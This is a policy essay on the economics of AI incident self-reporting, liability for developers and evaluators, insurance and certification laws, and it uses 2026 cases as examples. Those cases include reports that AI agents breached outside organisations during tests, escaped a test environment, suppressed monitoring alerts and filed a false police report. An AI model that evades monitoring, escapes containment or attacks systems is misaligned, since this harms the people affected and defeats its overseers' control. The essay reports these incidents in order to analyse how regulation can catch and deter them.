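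In 1993 Arun Malik noted that rewarding self-reporting means the regulator has to impose more fines. If 100 firms break the rule, a regulator that would have caught 20 of them and fined each $100m instead fines all 100 just under $20m each. If each fine costs $0.5m in legal work, the legal bill rises from $10m to $50m, so self-reporting lowers enforcement costs only if it saves more than $40m on investigations. In 1999 Robert Innes added that a firm that confesses can repair the damage immediately, a benefit that could be much larger. If prompt repair prevents $30m of harm per violation, repairing all 100 cases instead of 20 is worth another $2.4bn.

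The calculation changes when confessing costs a firm more than the fine. Customers may leave, and people who have read the confession may sue. The table assumes that this publicity costs the firm the same whether it confesses or gets caught:

| Cost of publicity | Average cost of hiding | Largest fine a confessing firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20m | $20m |
| $10m | $22m | $12m |
| $25m | $25m | $0 |
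| $50m | $30m | None: the regulator would have to pay the firm $20m |

A firm that confesses always faces bad publicity, which it would face only one time in five if it stayed quiet. Once that publicity costs more than $25m, forgiving the whole fine isn't enough to make confessing worthwhile. The regulator can also raise the fine for hiding a failure. If the publicity costs $50m, that fine has to be more than $200m to make confessing worthwhile, even when firms that confess pay no fine.

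Competition authorities get confessions more easily than AI regulators would because a cartel has several guilty members. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised immunity to the first company that reports a price-fixing cartel, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. If a member thinks that investigators have a 20% chance of finding the cartel and that its partner has an independent 50% chance of confessing, its chance of exposure is 60%, and it gets no immunity if it confesses second. A developer whose model misbehaves has no partner that might confess first. Its staff, its outside evaluators and the victims of the incident can create similar pressure by reporting the failure, but only if they know what happened and are free to talk.

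### A reason not to look

The argument so far assumes that a firm knows about its own violations, but often it has to search for them. Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 how liability can discourage this search. If a company is liable for every crime its employees commit, monitoring its staff deters some crimes but also helps prosecutors discover the rest. When the second effect is larger, a heavier fine can make the company monitor its staff less.

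Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico applied similar reasoning to pollution in 2000. Many firms audit their own compliance with environmental law and fear that regulators will use the results against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico concluded that fines should depend on how hard a firm looked for violations. Because regulators usually can't observe that, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested using observable actions, such as whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether it corrected it.

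For example, a developer is deciding whether to search a year of old logs for break-ins by its AI agents. The search costs $1m and has a 25% chance of finding one. The fine is $100m. If the developer doesn't search, a break-in comes to light 20% of the time. If it searches and hides what it finds, there are now documents to subpoena and employees who know, so the chance rises to 50%. This table compares what the developer would pay on average under four rules, leaving publicity aside:

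| Rule | Doesn't look | Looks and hides | Looks and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine for everyone | $5m | $13.5m | $26m |
| Regulators can't use the developer's own findings | $5m | $6m | $26m |
| Reporters pay $15m | $5m | $13.5m | $4.75m |
| Reporters pay just under $20m, with a $3m fine for not looking | $6.5m | $13.5m | $6m |

The developer doesn't look for failures under the full fine. It doesn't look under Kaplow and Shavell's price of just under $20m either, because looking and reporting would cost it $6m in all, compared with $5m for not looking. The lower price persuades a developer to report failures it already knows about, but gives it no reason to spend money looking for them.

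The second row is a legal privilege for audit findings, which removes most of the penalty for searching. A developer will then search if fixing a break-in is worth more than $4m to it, compared with $34m under the full fine. But the public and the victim may never hear about the break-in, and the privilege can protect a firm that finds a serious fault and does nothing about it.

A discount gets the developer to look for break-ins and report them, but it weakens deterrence because a break-in costs the developer only $15m. The regulator can restore deterrence by charging $20m to developers who report and raising the fine for those who don't to $125m. On average, not looking then costs a developer $6.25m, while looking and reporting costs $6m.

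A small fine is enough to enforce the duty to look, in the last row, because the developer saves only $1m by not searching. The example assumes that the regulator discovers half of the developers that don't search. But a developer can easily fake a search by running a few keywords over the logs and calling it a review. Embedded evaluators could help. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, is in a position to see whether anyone is really reading the logs.

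### What American polluters confessed to

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced fines for firms that report their own violations. If a firm finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine, but the firm still has to repay what it saved by breaking the rule. Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify.

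Most of the violations that firms disclosed were minor. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators detected, and found that over 90% of the disclosed ones concerned reporting and record-keeping. One explanation is that audits are good at finding missing paperwork. Another is that firms disclose violations that would bring little bad publicity, like those in the upper rows of the first table, and keep quiet about the rest.

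*Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* also found that hazardous-waste sites were more likely to disclose violations if regulators inspected them often, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. Sites that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and those with poor records benefited more. A firm hiding a serious violation could therefore report a minor one, such as a missing form, to make an inspection less likely.

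*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the best-known study of the policy, examines whether self-reporters deserve that trust. It compares facilities that reported violations and promised to police themselves with similar facilities that didn't, before and after the reports. Toffel and Short found that regulators moved enforcement away from the self-reporters, and that the self-reporters improved their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that the lighter enforcement seemed warranted.

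The 2008 version of the paper had more qualified results. Abnormal events that released toxic pollution fell on average among facilities that committed to self-policing, but Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with a history of problems. An even earlier version, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators relaxed most towards facilities with good records. Those would be the right facilities to relax towards, but the hazardous-waste study points in the opposite direction.

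Facilities chose whether to report, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the managers who reported had already decided to clean up. In that case, a report would help predict improvement without causing it. A regulator could still use reports to decide whom to inspect, but a legislator who expects a reporting scheme to make developers safer needs evidence that reporting causes improvement.

Starting with Oregon in 1993, many American states went further than the EPA by making firms' audit reports privileged or giving firms immunity for violations they disclosed. The EPA opposed these laws. In a 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures, the laws seemed to make little difference to whether plants audited themselves. This roughly matches the prediction in the second row of the table, since a privilege makes auditing less risky for a firm but doesn't pay for it.

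### The confessions of 2026

OpenAI's announcement of the attack on Hugging Face was hardly voluntary. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, on 16 July, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Exposure was therefore almost certain whether or not OpenAI made an announcement.

Anthropic's case is closer to the theory. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, after finding them in a review of its own evaluations, which it had misconfigured. The earliest breach dated back to April. But the timing suggests that the risk of exposure still mattered, because the disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when many organisations were presumably checking their own systems for uninvited AI agents.

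Disclosure was slower in the Australian case. OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the BBC reported the intrusion into a government healthcare database on 23 September. OpenAI may have taken part of those three months to notice the intrusion and part to tell Australia. A faster search would shorten the first delay, and a lower penalty for prompt reporting would shorten the second. Either way, Innes's benefit was lost, because the Australian government couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about.

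California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. He also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint's claim is narrower, because a loss of control during testing need not be an attack on anyone. No court has ruled on these claims.

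A developer could read California's suit against OpenAI as a punishment for disclosing failures. The most widely reported number in the suit came from OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The suit also describes how, on 20 September, an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. California could not have quoted this timeline without OpenAI's monitoring.

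The complaint also supports the opposite reading. Bonta accuses OpenAI of saying too little, and of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. By the time he sued, OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public. He also says that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court accepts those points, the suit will have penalised OpenAI for hiding failures and for not looking for them, in line with the economic models. In a statement reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the organisations affected and been singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has.

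The second reading fits the complaint better, but a rival's lawyer would probably still advise disclosing less. OpenAI's extra disclosures earned it no visible leniency, and nobody had promised any under the laws California is using. The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation per loss of control, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. It might count misled customers instead, which would make the penalties far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

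Anthropic's experience is little more encouraging. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI. So far he has sued only OpenAI. Anthropic's earlier disclosure might have helped, but its incidents were also less dramatic. On 12 November four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including a false report that one of Anthropic's models made to the Philadelphia police. Silence kept Google, Meta and SpaceX out of the opening paragraphs, but they were sued anyway.

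Other officials want more disclosure without offering developers anything in return. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Duties to report

Three sets of rules now require frontier developers to report some incidents, or soon will:

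| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents, mainly those that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | Similar incidents | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Between 2 and 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm |
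| Discount for reporting | None specified | None specified | No fixed discount, but fines must take account of commitments under the code |

All the deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. The EU code partly addresses this by asking its signatories to search for them, for example in police and media reports. The American laws require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but let them choose whether to include monitoring.

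That duty can also discourage frank self-assessment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had classed the model as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk. Under the framework, a "high" rating brings more obligations than a "medium" one. If breaking them is illegal, a developer has a reason to write vaguer promises or to test less thoroughly for the abilities that would trigger those obligations.

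SB 53 also covers little. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage came nowhere near the law's definition of a catastrophe, which Fortune gives as more than 50 deaths or $1bn in property damage. The law does cover models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers it. Outsiders most need to hear about near misses, because the catastrophes that could follow may never have happened before.

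The law's best feature, by the standard of the model, is confidentiality. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, which makes reporting less likely to lead to costly publicity. Suppose publicity would cost a developer $30m, the fine for hiding a failure is SB 53's maximum of $1m, and the chance of exposure is 20%. Hiding then costs $6.2m on average (20% of $31m). A confidential report is cheaper only if the developer thinks it has less than about a 21% chance of becoming public. Because the fine is so small, the developer is in effect comparing the risk of a leak by the state with that of a leak by its own staff. It will have noticed that what OpenAI told Bonta's office soon appeared in a public lawsuit, although OpenAI was responding to an investigation, not filing an SB 53 report.

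California therefore has almost nothing to discount. The EU has much more, because its maximum fine for a developer with $50bn in turnover is $1.5bn. If that developer hid an incident and had a 20% chance of being exposed, it would lose $306m on average, including the cost of bad publicity. If it reported the incident instead, the Commission could fine it as much as $275m and still leave it better off. Since regulators seldom impose the maximum, the discount would have to be much steeper. It would also have to be public and fixed in advance, because developers can't rely on leniency that is left to officials' discretion.

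American aviation encourages pilots to report their mistakes by limiting punishment. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' reports of near misses and removed their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Removing names would rarely protect frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them that a description of the model would usually identify its maker. A promise of reduced penalties could still encourage reporting if it bound state attorneys general as well as the body that receives the reports. It would be reasonable to exclude developers that had ignored their own monitoring, and to let victims still claim compensation.

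## Who should pay when a tested system causes harm?

If a certified AI model helps criminals black out a city, the victims can sue the developer that released it, and they may also want to sue the evaluator that cleared it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for laws that make private parties pay for misconduct they could have disrupted by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign the company's books, so making accountants pay for the frauds they let through gives them a reason to refuse.

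### Suing the gatekeeper

Gatekeeper liability makes sense only if penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak to deter misconduct and the gatekeeper has no strong reason of its own to refuse to cooperate. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and its refusal must stop the wrongdoer.

Frontier AI mostly fails the last condition. A developer can release a model whatever METR writes about it, so METR has no approval to withhold. If METR had to pay for harm done by models it described as safe, it would write fewer favourable reports, but developers could still release the same models. A law requiring a certificate before release would give evaluators the power to withhold approval.

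Such a law could also make evaluators far too cautious. Suppose an evaluator earns $2m for clearing a model and has to pay $500m if the model causes $500m of harm. It will refuse any model with more than a 0.4% chance of causing that harm. If the release would bring society $100m in benefits, it would be worthwhile at any risk below 20%. The evaluator pays for the harm when it clears a dangerous model but not for the lost benefits when it refuses a safe one, like a drug inspector whose career suffers only from approving a bad drug.

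Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. An AI evaluator could fill its report with disclaimers or agree to answer only narrow questions. Large transactions also involve several gatekeepers, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. Each of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, for example, could argue that the flaw that caused the harm was in another's part of the work.

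Liability also raises fees. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that higher fees may drive away only the law-abiding clients. Suppose an assessment costs an evaluator $2m, one client in five is careless, and each careless client has a 20% chance of costing the evaluator $50m in damages. If the evaluator can't tell its clients apart, it adds the average liability of $2m to everyone's fee, which brings the fee to $4m. Careful clients then leave, because a certificate is worth only $3.5m to them. It is worth $15m to a careless client that has no other way to reassure its customers. Once only careless clients remain, the fee rises to $12m to cover expected damages of $10m per client, and they still pay it.

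Hamdani points out that liability also gives evaluators a reason to test more thoroughly. If $1m of extra testing exposed every careless client, careless developers would stop applying, the fee would settle at $3m and careful clients would stay. Gatekeeper liability therefore works best when tests are good, and tests for dangerous abilities are still unreliable. METR charges no fee that it could raise to cover liability, so it might stop assessing models.

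### Too poor to deter

The usual objection to suing evaluators is that most of them couldn't pay. Steven Shavell explained in 1986 that this also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a "judgment-proof" party, one too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, treats a huge harm as if it were no larger than its own wealth.

Suppose that care costing $20m cuts the chance of a $10bn harm from 2% to 1%. This is worth $100m to society, so someone should clearly spend the $20m. The table shows what the care is worth to a party that has to pay for any harm it causes, up to everything it owns:

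| What the party has to lose | Value of the care to the party | Does it spend the $20m? |
|---|---|---|
| $10m (a small evaluator) | $0.1m | No |
| $500m (a mid-size developer) | $5m | No |
| $2bn | $20m | Only just |
| $10bn or more | $100m | Yes |

The developer with $500m and the evaluator with $10m both do nothing. Joint liability doesn't help, because together they have only $510m to lose.

Shavell also found that the problem is smaller if courts make a party pay only when it was negligent. Spending the $20m then removes all of the party's liability rather than half of it, so care becomes worthwhile for anyone with more than $1bn to lose. The developer in the example still wouldn't spend the money, because care would save it only $10m.

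In 1993 Ronald Dye applied similar reasoning to auditors, who are generally liable only if their work falls below a professional standard. Investors value an audit by a wealthy firm partly because they can collect damages from the firm if it was negligent. Wealth also determines whether the auditor meets the standard. If meeting it costs $0.5m more than a cursory audit, and a cursory audit brings a 2% chance of a judgment that takes all the auditor's wealth, only auditors with more than $25m will comply. If regulators tighten the standard so that compliance costs $1m more, auditors with between $25m and $50m will stop complying. A stricter standard for AI evaluation could therefore lead small evaluators to do worse work.

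Modest damages can backfire too. In Rothenberg's model, an auditor that fears for its reputation does more work than a lax standard requires, although clients expect this and give it little credit. The prospect of damages gives the auditor the option of falling below the standard and accepting the occasional lawsuit. If the damages are low enough, it does less work than it would if nobody could sue.

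Large damages could close firms that the market needs. Rothenberg reports that in 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability, because unlimited liability without enough insurance was keeping new firms out and threatening existing ones. There are even fewer AI evaluators than audit firms. After Enron, some American legal scholars proposed holding gatekeepers such as auditors liable without proof of fault, but capping damages at a multiple of the client's fees. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, so its cap would be zero.

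### Which companies have enough to lose?

The largest developers are much richer than the one in Shavell's problem. Google's parent company and Meta are worth more than $1tn each, and investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. If any of them had to pay for a $10bn harm, it would readily spend the $20m on care. Direct liability could therefore deter them from causing harms of that size, and suing their evaluators as well would do little except make the evaluators more cautious.

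This depends on victims winning their cases, which is hard when criminals rarely say which chatbot they used. If victims could trace only one in ten harms to the model responsible, the care would be worth $10m to the developer, and even a very rich one wouldn't pay for it.

Much larger harms make even the richest developers judgment-proof. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn. A precaution that cut the chance of an equally costly AI catastrophe from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 would be worth $1.6bn to society, but only $80m to a developer whose owners had $800bn to lose. That developer would take the precaution if it cost $20m but not if it cost $200m. Weil measures what a company can lose by its liquidation value, but its owners would also lose its future profits, so liability can deter more than his measure implies. Victims would still collect far less than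 $800bn, because a company that had just caused a catastrophe would be worth much less.

Mid-size developers and nonprofit evaluators are less able to pay damages. A rich developer could also put risky work into a small subsidiary, which would have little to lose unless courts let victims claim from the parent. Among the evaluators now working with developers, Accenture is the obvious exception because it is rich enough for liability to affect how carefully it works. However, it also has the most commercial reasons to please Anthropic.

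Shavell argued in 1984 that liability is better than regulation when firms understand the risks better than a regulator does, and that it is often cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation is better when firms couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. He concluded that society should often use both. Frontier developers understand their systems better than governments do, which favours liability for ordinary harms such as data leaks. Catastrophes favour regulation, because developers couldn't pay for the harm and it would be difficult to prove who was responsible. There are also few frontier developers, so regulating them would be cheap.

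### Insurers as verifiers

Governments could instead require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause, as most American states require of drivers. The mid-size developer wouldn't buy enough cover voluntarily. If it took no care, full cover for the $10bn harm would cost at least $200m, whereas its own expected loss is only $10m.

Compulsory insurance can improve this developer's behaviour only if the insurer can see whether the developer is careful. If it can, it charges a premium of $100m with care and $200m without, so the developer spends $20m on care to save $100m. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the developer no longer risks even its own $500m, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

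An insurer therefore needs good evaluations. Weil distrusts verifiers that developers choose and pay, and argues that insurers should commission the evaluations instead. An insurer that is too lenient charges too little and loses money on claims. It could hire the same specialists a verifier would, or pay an independent evaluator, which would then answer to a client that loses money when the evaluator is wrong.

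Weil's main example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund and which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Drivers may not pay much for that feature, but insurers pay the claims when their customers hit someone. Under Weil's proposal, the government would set how much insurance developers must carry and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which AI models are safe.

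The policies would cover a developer's whole operation, not just individual models. This is an advantage over certifying finished models, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test. A new training run would trigger a fresh assessment, as would publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run a copy.

Insurers have little loss history for frontier AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much data, and that they can charge more when the evidence is thin. Developers could then save money by making their systems easier to evaluate. He accepts that a developer that can't afford the premium may have to slow down, and considers this a sign that the arrangement is working. That is fair if the premium is about right, but insurers that charge too much could keep safe newcomers out of the market.

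Competition could also make the premium too low. Suppose the true risk is 1% and five insurers each estimate it with a typical error of half a percentage point. The lowest estimate will average about 0.4%. The developer will choose that insurer and pay about $42m for cover that should cost $100m. Experienced insurers know that the winning bid is often the most optimistic one and raise their prices to allow for it, but it is hard to judge how much to add without a loss history.

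### What insurers sell in 2026

Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies covering losses from chatbot errors. Cyber insurers have extended their cover to security failures caused by AI and to deepfake fraud, and some AI companies insure their agents. These policies mostly cover frequent, modest losses.

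Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted much broader exclusions. A business's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its chatbot.

The largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. An insurer with $300m at stake would gain only $3m from the $20m of care in Shavell's problem, so it wouldn't insist that the developer take that care.

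This also limits compulsory insurance. An insurer that could pay at most $1bn would gain $10m from the care, which costs $20m. Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks, because a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, which therefore has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

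He also argues that preventing insurable losses, for example by containing agents and protecting models from theft, mostly reduces extreme risks as well. This is convincing for escaped agents, which can do small or large amounts of damage. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because insurers may never see the small claims that would make them worry about large ones.

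### Harms too large to insure

One remedy for harms that no insurer can cover is to share the bill among developers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American law on nuclear accidents, the owners of every licensed reactor must contribute if the damages from an accident at any of them exceed the operator's insurance. The contributions total roughly $16bn, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that level.

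Weil suggests a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which every developer would pay part of what the responsible one couldn't. In Shavell's problem, the others would owe $9.5bn if a developer with $500m caused the $10bn harm. That developer's own incentive to be careful wouldn't change, but the $20m of care would be worth $95m to its rivals, so they would have good reason to demand it. But they would need to inspect a competitor's secrets to do so, and they might also call a newcomer unsafe to keep it out of the market.

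The responsible developer has to pay first. If ten rich developers split the $10bn equally, the one at fault would owe only $1bn, and the care would be worth $10m to it. It would then skip precautions it would take if it had to pay alone.

Governments can also promise to pay the largest claims, as the American government does for terrorism insurance. That scheme covers losses of up to $100bn a year, and Weil notes that Congress could choose a different limit for AI. A government guarantee helps victims, but it weakens insurers' incentive to require care if it starts at too small a loss. If taxpayers paid everything above $1bn, the insurer would have no reason to insist on the $20m of care. If they paid only above $5bn, the care would be worth $50m to the insurer, so it would insist.

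Weil's other remedy is punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. He proposes that courts charge developers for near misses according to the catastrophe their practices nearly caused. Suppose a practice has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1tn catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing a near miss that does $5m of damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100m, but a developer with $20bn to lose bears only $2m of it. To make it bear the other $98m, a court would have to charge about $4.9bn for the near miss.

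The developer could pay that award, but it couldn't pay for a real catastrophe. However, the award is almost a thousand times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more are constitutional. It has also let courts consider the harm the conduct could have caused, so a large award might be upheld. A court would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened, and developers would have another reason to hide near misses unless the law reduced awards against those that reported them.

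### Can a certificate protect a developer in court?

Supporters of independent verification have often wanted to reward developers who volunteer for it by protecting them somewhat from lawsuits. Stronger protection makes the certificate more attractive, but it also gives certified developers less reason to take more care than the certificate requires.

The table applies this to Shavell's problem. It assumes that a developer can get certified without spending the $20m, and that the certificate defeats a given share of the lawsuits that victims would otherwise win:

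| Lawsuits the certificate defeats | What the certificate saves a careful developer with $10bn or more | Value of the $20m of care to that developer | Value of the care to a developer with $2.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100m | $25m |
| One in ten | $10m | $90m | $22.5m |
| Half | $50m | $50m | $12.5m |
| All | $100m | $0 | $0 |

A certificate that gives developers only weak protection from lawsuits does little harm, but it also gives them little reason to apply for one. If the certificate blocks half of the lawsuits, the smaller developer stops taking care, and if it blocks all of them, both developers do.

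A full shield could work if the certificate required the $20m of care. Without a shield, a developer with $1.5bn to lose wouldn't take that care, because doing so would save it only $15m. With a shield, it would save $30m, so it would spend the $20m and apply. The certificate would work like a negligence rule in which the verifier, instead of a judge, decides what counts as reasonable care. The verifier would have to know which precautions matter and insist on them, even though developers choose among competing verifiers. Weil objects that a shield replaces an incentive to reduce risk in any cost-effective way with an incentive to do only what earns the shield.

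California's original SB 813 of 2025 would have made certification an affirmative defence, meaning that a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the bill as a "certification shield". Legislators first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut, and then removed it, according to the successive versions of the bill reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

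Under the version that became law on 9 September 2026, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A developer can use the audit as evidence of care, but a court can still find it liable. In a July essay, Weil treated the bill as having failed and criticised a liability shield that the final law doesn't contain. Audits remain voluntary, so developers in California have only a modest legal reason to get one.

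Connecticut's pilot sets out more precisely when a certificate counts as evidence. The relevant provisions of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) take effect in October 2027 and let the state approve up to five verification organisations. The pilot ends in March 2031. A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the state approved the verifier to assess. The evidence is inadmissible if the attorney general or a state agency brings the case, so a developer in OpenAI's current position in California couldn't cite its certificate.

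The law withdraws these provisions from a developer that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. This exception applies to the whole provision on using the certificate in court, which allows it in private lawsuits but keeps it out of the state's cases. A reckless developer's lawyer might therefore argue that the certificate can be used in a case brought by the attorney general, though legislators presumably didn't intend that.

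Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation, presents the use of verification in private lawsuits as an incentive to take part. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), the Connecticut business lobby CBIA complained that a nearly identical provision in another bill offered no "true legal safe harbor" and questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. By the table's logic, this complaint counts in the law's favour, because a certificate that disappoints businesses is less likely to replace real care. But such a certificate may also leave the five verifiers with few clients.

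Connecticut may also suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verifier's programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm exposes a material flaw in the verifier's methods. This penalty avoids part of the judgment-proof problem, because a small nonprofit that couldn't pay damages could still lose its approval. It would deter a verifier only as much as its future work was worth, and only if the harm came to light before the pilot ended.

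## What if nobody ever learns whether the test was right?

Connecticut can revoke a verifier's approval only after a model it verified has caused harm. Most of the incentives in the earlier sections also reward or punish an evaluator for something that comes to light later, but with catastrophic risks it may never come to light.

### Goods that buyers can't judge

A shopper can inspect a shirt before buying it and judge a restaurant after eating there. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind of purchase, the credence good, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. A patient who has had an appendix removed, for example, usually feels well whether or not it was diseased.

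Monika Causholli and Robert Knechel argued in 2012 that a company audit is a credence good. The auditor decides how much checking the accounts need and then does it, and outsiders can't tell how well it did either job. So it can do too little work, do more than necessary or charge for work it didn't do. AI evaluation fits the description at least as well, since a report of "no dangerous abilities found" reads the same after a careless search as after a thorough one.

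Company audits get some feedback, because companies sometimes correct their accounts or collapse. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judge auditors by whether their opinions were accurate, and conclude that audits of public companies are better than most people think. Regulators have called this measure simplistic, but tests for catastrophic AI risks lack even a simplistic measure of accuracy.

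In a 2006 survey of credence goods, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer identified two conditions that help keep sellers honest. Either the buyer can hold the seller responsible for a bad result, or the buyer can check which service the seller provided. Only the first requires someone to learn how things turned out.

### What someone has to find out

This table lists what each incentive needs to work, and whether AI provides it:

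| Mechanism | What someone must observe afterwards | How soon | Available for everyday harms? | Available for catastrophic harms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | That the developer broke a rule | Before the gain outgrows the fine | Usually | Only for breaches of procedure, such as a skipped test |
| Reputation | That the evaluator cleared a dangerous model | While the evaluator still needs new work | Often, within days or weeks of release | Almost never before a disaster |
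| Back-checks | A second measurement of the same model | Before the model or its settings change | Yes, if the test is easy to repeat | Only whether two tests agree |
| Liability | The harm, and which model caused it | While the responsible party can still pay | Sometimes, if victims can trace it | Only after a disaster that nobody can fully pay for |
| Self-reporting discounts | Failures that the developer hid | In time to repair the damage | Sometimes, through users, staff or victims | At most for near misses |
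| Accuracy bonuses | Whether the verdict was true | Before the evaluator's final payment | Yes, for common failures | No |

Penalties and back-checks do best in the last column because both can be used before a disaster happens. But a fine for skipping a test doesn't ensure that the test is good, and the back-checks in Gujarat worked because engineers could measure the pollution itself.

The last two columns differ mostly in frequency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such a check, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, a 99% chance would require 459 audits if one piece of work in 100 would fail, and about 4,600 if one in 1,000 would.

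### Waiting 33 years

Suppose that one in every 1,000 models that a careful evaluator clears leads to a disaster, and that the evaluator clears thirty a year. On average, the first disaster comes after about 33 years. An evaluator ten times worse would have to wait only about three years, but its record could easily look just as good for a while:

| Years without a disaster | Chance of this record for the careful evaluator | Chance of this record for the worse evaluator | Chance that an evaluator with this record is the careful one |
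|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 74% | 57% |
| 3 | 91% | 40% | 69% |
| 10 | 74% | 5% | 94% |

The last column assumes that outsiders at first thought the two were equally likely. Ten clean years would be good evidence if a single evaluator cleared every model. If five evaluators shared the work, each would clear six models a year, and ten clean years would raise the probability only to 63%. It would take about 3,000 releases without a disaster, or a century at 30 releases a year, to show with 95% confidence that the true disaster rate was no higher than one in 1,000.

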